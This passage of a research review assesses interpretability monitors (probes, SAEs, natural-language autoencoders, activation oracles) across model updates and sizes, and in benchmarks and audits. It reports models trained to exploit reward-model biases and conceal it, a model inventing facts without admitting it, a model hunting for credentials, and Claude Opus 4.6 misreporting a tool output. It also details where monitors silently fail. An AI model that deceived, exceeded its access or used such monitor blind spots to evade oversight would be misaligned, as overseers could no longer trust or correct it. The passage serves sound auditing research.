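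Realignment works only if a linear probe can still read the information. An affine map followed by a linear probe is also a linear probe, so if a newly fitted probe fails, no affine map can make the old one work. After RECAP training stopped, newly fitted probes could no longer read most of the extra content that the training had made readable.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained them on the original models and tested them unchanged after two kinds of update, quantization and fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision so that it needs less memory. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and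 QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Each percentage below is a share of the cases tested for that kind of update. A case is one combination of model, property, layer, specific update and training sample.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
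|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Dingeto describes Duan's result as the same drift, but it is much milder. Most of Duan's probes got somewhat worse after fine-tuning, and about one in seven became unusable by Duan's standard. These results don't show that larger models drift less, because Dingeto continued training the target models themselves, while Duan added low-rank updates, and the two papers tested different properties. Duan's two models also come from different families, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

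How well the probes held up depended heavily on the property they detected. Across all updates, the AUC of privacy probes fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Duan suggests that concrete personal details may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Some of the fine-tuning also targeted personal information directly, which probably contributed. If Duan is right about variance, this matters for other tools too, because FVE gives little weight to low-variance content.

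Duan's repair was also a map fitted without labels. In a separate test of 216 cases, 105 didn't need repair and the map repaired the other 111. The criterion was fairly lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. But the typical result was much better. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair failed when Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, so its success depended on a correspondence between the two versions.

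### Whether anyone would notice a stale probe

A probe has no reconstruction score, and it still outputs numbers between 0 and 1 after the target model has changed. Duan therefore calls the failure invisible without remeasurement. For the properties in this study, the developer can easily remeasure by running the old labelled test prompts through the new model. The labels remain valid because a prompt containing a phone number still contains one after fine-tuning. A probe that detects whether the model intends to deceive would need new labels, since fine-tuning may have changed the intention.

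Even a developer who remeasures a probe after an update could miss a large loss by checking only AUC, which averages over all possible alarm thresholds, while the developer uses just one. Across all updates, the median AUC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014. But a monitor that runs on every conversation must raise few false alarms, and at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the median share of true cases that these probes caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

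Duan also trained a statistical model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. Such predictions could help a developer decide what to check first. The predictor did clearly better than simple averages on a kind of update it hadn't seen. On an unseen target model, it ranked the failures only slightly better than the averages did, with a rank correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.64. There were only two target models, so the predictor had little data on how failures differ between models.

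### SAEs moved from base models to chat models

Unlike a probe, an SAE has a built-in measure of fit, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which developers can compute on the new model without labels. If training rotates the activations, the dictionary's directions no longer fit them, and the FVE should fall.

Researchers often train an SAE on a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and reuse it on the chat model made from that base model. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million dictionary entries on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to conversations with later versions. Some of the SAE's features controlled a harmful behaviour brought out by fine-tuning, so a reused tool can be informative about new behaviour.

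Researchers usually test whether an SAE trained on a base model works on the chat version by measuring how much the chat model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activation. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) concludes that an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B can transfer to the chat version, since it raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. But the test used ordinary web text, which gives a chat model little occasion to do anything specific to chat. Both increases were also large, so the result shows that the SAE damaged the two models about equally, not that it worked well on either.

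*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, used a more demanding test. It compared SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on the chat version, using 1,024 responses written by the chat model. The base SAEs raised the chat model's loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and that any new chat-specific features have less effect on the next token.

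If this explanation is right and the new features barely affect the next token, an SAE could miss all of them and still pass the test. Those features might include the ones an auditor is looking for. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) points out that many behaviours of interest first appear during fine-tuning. The paper studies crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for a model before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can see which features are new or changed.

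FVE is sometimes more sensitive than the loss. In tests on Mistral-7B that excluded a few outlier activations, a base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10 and had an FVE of 0.61, while a native SAE raised it by 0.08 and had an FVE of 0.69. A developer who looked only at the loss would have seen almost no difference and missed the base SAE's poorer reconstruction. On the first version of Gemma 2B, base SAEs failed to transfer to the chat model, whose weights had moved unusually far from those of the base model. That failure was easy to notice because nearly every standard measure showed it.

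These numbers don't measure whether the labels are still correct. Researchers wrote the labels for the base model, and fine-tuning could give a direction a new use. For example, a direction labelled "apologies" might also become active when the chat model is about to refuse. The label would then be incomplete, even if the reconstruction remained just as accurate. To detect this, a researcher would have to score the old labels on the chat model's own conversations and compare the results with scores for newly written labels.

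### NLAs on later versions of a model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same target, but they say they didn't study this carefully, and they give no figures. They typically train the NLA on a version of Claude from early in its fine-tuning. It also appears to work on the purely pretrained model and on separate versions that branch off from the same ancestor.

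The claim is plausible, since these versions share most of their training. But "good transfer" could mean that the FVE stayed high, that the explanations still read well, or that their claims stayed as accurate. The first two could hold without the third. For example, fine-tuning might give the target a weak new feature for a hidden goal. The NLA was not trained on this feature, and the feature barely affects the FVE, so the verbalizer could keep writing fluent text about the topic of the conversation without mentioning the goal.

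A native NLA would also have the advantage of starting with the target model's knowledge. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model with an implanted goal, they made the NLA from that model, so the verbalizer's starting weights already contained knowledge related to the goal. An NLA made from an earlier version of the model would lack this knowledge. A useful experiment would apply both NLAs to the altered model and compare their FVEs and how often each reveals the goal.

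### Moving a tool between model sizes

Moving a tool to a larger model requires a map that also changes the number of dimensions in the activation. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits affine maps between language models of different sizes and uses them to transfer the weights of SAEs. It finds that small and large models represent information in very similar ways. Probes transferred this way also performed well. The main practical benefit is that starting with an SAE from a small model and training it further on the large one can halve the compute needed for training.

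The further training matters because the mapped reconstructions cover only part of the larger model's space. If the map takes vectors with 512 numbers to vectors with 4,096, the reconstructions all lie in a slice with at most 512 dimensions, however good the small model's SAE is. Anything the larger model represents outside this slice is lost. As the variance argument implies, the FVE drops noticeably only if the lost content accounts for much of the variance, so the moved SAE could miss exactly what is new in the larger model without anyone noticing.

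A different approach uses one reader with a separate adapter for each target model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes what is in effect an activation oracle for several models. The adapter converts a target's activation into a series of vectors that the reader processes like the start of a prompt. The first stage of training freezes the reader and trains the adapter so that the reader can reproduce the text that produced the activation. The second stage trains the adapter and a small set of weights added to the reader to answer questions about that text. For another target, the researchers can keep the trained reader and train only a new adapter, with little or no loss in the quality of the answers.

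This design separates the size of the target from the size of the tool, which the standard NLA recipe can't do. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning.

| Target model | Reader | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
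| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 0.299 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

With the same 4-billion-parameter reader, answers about larger targets were no worse. The two Gemma models, the only pair from one family, have almost equal scores. Enlarging the reader from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters changed the scores more than any change of target in the table. This suggests that when an NLA for a larger model gives better explanations, much of the improvement could come from the larger verbalizer.

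Some of a better reader's improvement may come from guessing. When Zhao and colleagues removed the activation but kept the reader's question-answering training, the reader still did fairly well on classification questions, though much worse at retrieving facts. All the questions were about the content of texts of up to 64 tokens, so the scores don't show whether the reader could report a large target model's intentions. The reader also doesn't reconstruct the activation, so the study can't test whether FVE stays high while the answers get worse.

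Dingeto argues that adapters between models should work because the models' activations differ by an affine map. Zhao and colleagues' success only weakly supports this, because their standard adapter is a small attention network, which can do much more than an affine map.

### Repeating the recipe on a larger model

Training a new tool avoids drift, but the settings of the recipe may not carry over. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's verbalizer is quite sensitive to one such setting, the constant that multiplies the activation before the verbalizer receives it. They try several values and, for each, compare a warm start on correct summaries with one on shuffled summaries. They then choose the value for which correct summaries help most, since this shows that the verbalizer is using the activation. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a value near the 75th percentile of activation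 lengths at the chosen layer. A developer would have to measure this percentile again for each target model.

A badly chosen constant would probably lower the FVE, because less information would reach the verbalizer. But a badly chosen layer might not lower it, because the FVE can be excellent at that layer even if the larger model uses a different layer to represent the plan or belief that interests an auditor.

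## Tests of whether explanations predict behaviour

Some failures, such as a badly chosen layer, don't show up in the FVE and can be detected only by comparing the explanations with what the target model does. Karvonen and colleagues published a broad test of this kind, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in August 2026. CHIVE finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompts to see what changes that behaviour, and checks whether interpretability tools help another model predict the results.

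### How CHIVE builds its questions

Most earlier tests planted a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion on the right answer, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. The researcher knows the cause in advance, but these tests cover only one narrow kind of behaviour. CHIVE starts from the behaviour, then looks for its cause.

The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed.

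Opus then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the fixed question for each one. After 10 to 15 such experiments, it writes an explanation, and a judge model scores how well the experiments support it. Karvonen and colleagues keep only the investigations whose explanations score well. They still don't treat those explanations as true, and instead take the answers to their test questions from the measured effects of the edits.

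Each question is a claim that one edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers discard cases in between, so that labels are less likely to be wrong by chance. With 30 responses, a rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. A true change of 25 points could therefore easily produce a measured change of 35, but would rarely produce one of 50.

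The random-number function from the first section shows how this works. It computes Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma-3-27B said 2 to 9. These are some of the edits that Opus tried, with the label that each would get under the rule:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change in points | Label |
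|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) | – | – |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) | 83 | True |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | 43 | Discarded |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining both parameters | 73% | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | False |

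The false claims are plausible because each comes from a hypothesis that Opus selected for testing. The table also gives a reason for caution about the written explanations. The edit that asked for bugs halved the error rate, yet the investigator's report lists the hypothesis behind it as refuted.

Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that didn't recur when they repeated the edit. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 of 4,041 for Qwen3-8B.

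### No uplift from three tools

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and one claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The transcript-only baseline gets nothing else. The other predictors can also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, the predictor submits one question per call about a chosen stretch of the transcript. An NLA call returns explanations for up to 32 token positions, and an SAE call returns the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions.

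The predictor can't edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The measure is again AUC, for which 0.5 is chance. For Gemma-3-27B, the results were:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

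No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The paper reports that the NLA's effect on Opus was −0.006 in this comparison and −0.012 in another, where the 95% interval includes zero. On Qwen3-8B, no tool beat the baseline either.

Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to get uplift from the tools, but none produced any. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64. AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every interval included zero. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's explanation of every token, so that it couldn't miss the right one. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. They also restored all the claims they had filtered out, and repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on.

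Reasoning mode raised the transcript-only baseline's AUC to 0.87, which could have left the tools little room to help. But when the researchers kept only the claims on which the baseline was unsure, its AUC dropped to 0.78 and the tools still added nothing.

### What the tools told the predictor

The tools changed the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus switched its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and on 10% of those where it didn't. More than four-fifths of these switches were to "no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%.

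One case suggests why the switches went that way. Gemma wrote a story about an actor's secret philanthropy from a headline saying that he "Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity theme. The NLA's explanation at the word "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor concluded that the word didn't matter. The predictor had treated an omission as evidence, which is risky because the NLA's training allows omissions.

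Sometimes the explanation misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA described the model as listing famous streamers, a reasonable guess because xQc is one. Given this explanation, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

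The explanations also led to some correct predictions. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM only turns text into vectors and can't write replies. The predictor had to judge whether a reminder that a chatbot must answer in natural language would fix this mistake. The NLA's explanations never mentioned the difference between models that produce vectors and models that write text, so the predictor correctly inferred that the reminder wouldn't help.

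Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. Among 479 claims where the edit did matter, the NLA text that the predictor had requested stated the causal link for only 3. Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, these hints predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated what a reader could already see in the transcript.

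There may be a limit to how well any reading of activations can predict behaviour. Two models might both write "xqc", one by copying the default and the other by recalling a famous streamer. Their activations at that word could be nearly identical, but only the first model would respond to a change in the default. To detect this difference in how the models compute their answers from the prompt, a tool might need access to the models' weights, or to activations at many positions and layers.

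Bazzani and Mossing lean towards this view because of their own test, in which the hint is a small square beside a wrong option. A judge model reads the NLA's explanation at that square and estimates whether the hint caused Qwen3-8B's error. The test uses 438 errors that disappear without the hint and 438 that don't, matched for difficulty. The NLA's score improved early in training. After that, neither further training nor changes to the NLA's design improved it, though the design changes helped on most other evaluations. They suggest that the activations may contain little about what the model would do without the hint, and that the NLA already reports what there is. The results would also fit if the activations contained more but the reconstruction objective didn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it.

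Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues offers some indirect support. They trained models to answer CHIVE claims about themselves, and the trained models did nearly as well as Opus did when reading the transcript. If a model could draw on its own internal state, it should learn this task better than another model would. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, they did as well as the model the data described. Either models can't access the useful information about themselves, or this amount of training doesn't teach them to use it.

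The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B to write free-form explanations of their own behaviour. At both sizes, the explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but made strong readers' predictions worse. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found self-explanations helpful, although their questions were about classifications of tabular data such as medical profiles, which are much tidier than CHIVE's conversations.

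### Why two zeros say nothing about size

CHIVE gives strong evidence that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee useful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.71 for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, but their released NLA for that model gave no uplift over a transcript alone. The results on models with 8 and 27 billion parameters don't show that the tool fails with scale, because zero uplift on both is equally compatible with a tool that doesn't work for this task at any size, or with a slight uplift that changes with size but is too small to detect with about 1,300 claims.

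Even a difference between the two models would have been hard to interpret. They come from different families, and different groups trained their NLAs and SAEs. The questions also differ, because CHIVE builds them from each model's behaviour. The same 4,714 prompts yielded 1,497 usable claims for Qwen3-8B but only 1,076 for Qwen3.5-397B, because the more capable model had fewer oddities with a concrete cause.

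### An auditing game with a hidden motive

Tools have done better in auditing games, in which a researcher trains a hidden trait into a model and an auditor who doesn't know the trait tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly.

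The variant was first trained on invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly lists 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must find the root cause, which is that the model has learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon and is exploiting them, rather than just notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette.

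The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tools varied between runs. It could find the root cause using only an NLA and conversation with the target, without seeing any training data. In a typical successful run, it prompted the target to show one of the odd behaviours, read the NLA's explanations across the response, and found text describing the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's training data contained only general text, not the invented documents.

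SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Unlike an SAE, an NLA isn't limited to a fixed dictionary of features.

But the NLA had another advantage. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it might have mentioned reward models whatever activation it received. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a similar problem with Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. An oracle built from Qwen produced the censored facts more readily when it received no activations, so its answers weren't evidence that it was reading the target's state.

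The choice of layer provides some evidence against this explanation for the Haiku game. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for the three Claude models in the comparison above, mentioned specific biases but never reward models. If the verbalizer had only been repeating what its weights contained, the layer shouldn't have made such a difference. Running the successful NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku would be a more direct check.

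An auditor with only the later NLA would have read fluent explanations, many of them correct about chocolate or doctors, with no sign that the motive was missing. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem with versions of Qwen3-8B that keep a word secret. For six of the secret words, their NLA revealed the word more often when given an activation from a layer earlier than the one it was trained on. An NLA that received activations from 28 layers at once did better on these six models.

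Some details of the game limit how far the NLA's success generalises. When the agent could search the documents used in pretraining, it found the fictional Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA was close to a distraction. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. That change seems reasonable, but it rewards the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

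### Why the games and CHIVE disagree

Karvonen and colleagues think that hidden traits are easy to find because training a model to have them leaves conspicuous traces. An auditor can look for concepts in the tool's output that appear nowhere in the conversation, which works well on models that keep a word secret. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by a feature of the prompt, so nothing in the output stands out.

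Other experiments support the first half of this account. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of them. A good test would be to repeat an auditing game on a model trained with such a mixture. If the tools no longer helped auditors find the hidden behaviour, though the model still had it, the earlier success would have depended on the traces.

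NLAs also reveal things about models that nobody has altered, so implanted traits can't be the whole explanation. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B essays, blog posts and book excerpts and asked it about the writer's native language, the writer's age or the book's period. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the text itself. Qwen's activations therefore contained information that it didn't use when asked directly.

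Another test used 62 office tasks that Qwen couldn't complete because a required tool was broken. In the cases that were kept, Qwen invented the missing fact and didn't admit it. Some NLA explanations at the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen represented the fact as made up. The judge gave a similar verdict on only about 1% of honest transcripts. The result varied too much between training runs to compare different versions of the NLA, but it concerned behaviour that nobody had trained into Qwen.

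In both these successes and the Haiku game, the auditor wants to know what the model represents, and the reader can't, or at least doesn't, get this from the transcript. In CHIVE, the question is which part of a visible prompt caused a visible behaviour. An NLA is better suited to the first kind of question because its explanations describe content and hardly ever causes. This seems to explain the difference better than implanted traces alone, though the traces probably made the Haiku game easier.

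The reader's ability also matters. Opus 4.8 inferred the native language and the period from the text alone far more accurately than Qwen3-8B did with the NLA's help. If a comparison across model sizes uses a copy of the target as the reader, the reader improves as the target grows, and the uplift can shrink even if the explanations are just as good.

CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, mostly coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations that tools can detect. They add that failing on simple behaviours with checkable causes is hardly encouraging for harder ones. That argument is fair for claims about causes, but it applies less to whether a tool can detect deliberate lying by a model.

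Supporters of NLAs often say that the tool is meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this claim using four case studies from the original NLA paper. They described each behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the paper came out, and asked for five hypotheses. For every behaviour and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. A capable model could therefore have proposed the causes without an NLA. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have made them easier to guess. An NLA may also help researchers decide which of five plausible guesses to test first.

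### Reading an answer before the model gives it

A simpler test is whether a tool can predict what the model is about to say. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that activation oracles often can't. An oracle reached an AUC of 0.55 when asked which of two options the target model would choose, using the tokens immediately before the response. When the target was about to answer an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, the oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem.

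The oracle recovered some information from the activations. It scored 0.38 at predicting the next tokens in a model's written reasoning and 0.45 at predicting the previous ones, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary language model given the same input tokens scored 0.30 and 0.20. Nearby words were evidently easier to recover than a decision. A linear probe separated flattering answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data, so its AUC on new data is probably lower.

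Researchers tested NLAs on a harder version of the arithmetic test. They gave about 900 competition problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and required an immediate answer, so that any working had to happen inside the model. They checked whether the NLA's explanation from just before the answer contained a sensible method, intermediate values and the upcoming answer. The explanations often mentioned the answer among other numbers but rarely singled it out. Some contained a correct formula. For a question about the number of diagonals of an octagon, for example, Gemma's explanation gave the general formula for polygons and the result, 20. Few explanations contained a coherent chain of reasoning.

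Explanations of errors were rarer still. Of the 763 problems Gemma got wrong, the explanation clearly indicated a plausible mistake in only two. One of these asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. According to the NLA, Gemma was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime", a composite number that passes a common test for primes. This is consistent with its answer, since 561 is a famous pseudoprime. When the researchers corrected the explanation and steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and corrected versions, it gave the right answer.

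The controls undermine this apparently strong confirmation. The researchers chose 65 errors that seemed suitable for steering. The vector made for each problem corrected 11 of them, and a vector made for a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to correct a wrong answer, regardless of the content of the edited explanation. Without this control, the pseudoprime case would have looked like a successful causal test.

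The explanations for Gemma (27 billion parameters) and Llama (70 billion) were similar in quality and much better than those for Qwen (7 billion), so quality showed no clear decline with size. But the three models come from different families and differ in mathematical ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

An NLA can have a good FVE on general text and still do worse than a constant guess on the prompts an auditor cares about. Qwen's NLA reconstructed the activation better than a single fixed vector on only 10 of the 39 easier problems that Qwen solved, and changing the key number in a problem made almost no difference to the reconstruction. Calculating the FVE on those problems would have given a warning. Much of the error was a constant offset, and after correction for it, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions beat the fixed vector. The NLA could therefore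 still distinguish between problems, even though it largely ignored the numbers.

### Rebuilding activations without rebuilding behaviour

The tests so far evaluate a tool by its text. A test can also leave out the text and measure whether a better copy of an activation produces more faithful behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it did not.

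The researchers used posts in which people describe a moral conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Some prompts also included a suggestion that the poster was at fault. The researchers ran a fixed response through the model with and without the suggestion, which gave two sets of predictions for each next word. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model would behave under one prompt as it would under the other.

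They trained it in two ways. One version learned to reproduce the activations from the other prompt, much as SAEs and NLAs learn to reconstruct. The other learned to match the model's output probabilities directly. The measure of success was

recovery = 1 − L/D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prompts' predictions before any edit, and L is what remains afterwards. If the divergence falls from 0.10 to 0.08, recovery is 20%. If the edit makes the predictions more different than they were, recovery is negative.

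On an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, training on outputs recovered 47.8% of the difference, compared with 20.4% for training on activations. On the small Google model Gemma-4-E4B, training on activations could give negative recovery. Yet on both models the version trained on activations reproduced them more accurately, so choosing by reconstruction quality would have selected the version that copied the behaviour less well.

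The mathematics explains how this can happen. For a small error e in an activation, the resulting divergence in the model's predictions is approximately

½ eᵀFe,

where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Reconstruction training minimises eᵀe, which treats all directions alike. Suppose the predictions have a sensitivity of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An error of 0.1 in the sensitive direction has a squared size of only 0.01 but causes a divergence of 0.05. An error of 0.5 in the other direction has a squared size of 0.25 and causes a divergence of 0.00125. The first error looks 25 times smaller and does 40 times as much damage.

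Im and colleagues tested a network that had to predict the activations for a different prompt, not an SAE or an NLA. That task is harder than compressing and rebuilding the same activation, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary reconstruction. They also didn't compare target models of different sizes within a family. Their result still suggests that researchers who put a reconstruction back into the target model should measure how the model's predictions change on the behaviour of interest, not just on ordinary text.

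Their method also showed that much of the suggestion's influence passed through the wording of the question and through filler such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than through the words that carried the reasoning. The suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%, but only about 4 of 500 responses openly acknowledged it. An auditor who runs an NLA only on the words that carry the reasoning could therefore miss the influence. Explaining every token would avoid that mistake, but it didn't help the predictor on CHIVE's short transcripts, so choosing better positions is unlikely to be enough by itself.

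## Experience in audits of frontier models

CHIVE ran every edit, so it could score every prediction. Someone who audits a model shortly before its release usually has no such results to check against and must decide from other evidence whether to believe an explanation. Anthropic ran all the audits described here on its own models, and it also built the tools and most of the checks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes work with SAEs and an early NLA verbalizer, which Anthropic then called an activation oracle. The verbalizer wrote 256 tokens of free text about each activation rather than answering questions.

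### What Anthropic checked before using the tools

Anthropic trained the SAE and the verbalizer on snapshots from partway through Opus 4.6's training and then applied them to later snapshots. It confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable, but reports only that the verbalizer's explanations remained relevant and useful. As with the reused tools discussed earlier, neither check shows whether the labels and explanations were still correct.

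Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners, provides some evidence that features do change their use. It reports that the effects of individual SAE features on behaviour often changed during the later stages of training. The two observations show why a stable score can't rule out such a change, but they come from different models and so don't prove that a stable score hid one.

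A label can also describe a feature's content correctly and still mislead about its effect. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Amplifying this feature often made the model stop and refuse to continue, although an auditor would expect it to encourage the search. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the risky act and a negative connotation.

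### English messages answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't needed to trigger the switch. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian at the word "next", which came before "vodka" in the message, and at "sitting" it described broken English, probably translated from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next".

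Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts of this kind, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers therefore suspected, and later found, faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

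This is the most convincing published case, because the explanations suggested something outside the model that the researchers could look for and might not have found. Retraining without the faulty examples would show whether they caused the switching.

The explanations were useful here even though they were inaccurate. At "next", the verbalizer produced the false claim that the message opened with Russian. A test of claim accuracy would count this as an error, but the claim probably reflected what the model represented. The verbalizer might also have inferred it from its own weights, as in the Haiku game. The matching SAE result is therefore valuable, because an SAE is too simple to make such an inference.

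### A tool result that the model misreported

In another test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's output and didn't mention the conflict. SAE features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

They computed an attribution graph, which estimates how a model's internal features contribute to one another and to its output. According to the graph, the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its report, this earlier answer outweighed the tool's 92. The verbalizer's text mentioned deception only from the misreported answer onwards. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive, but registered the discrepancy once it had written 491.

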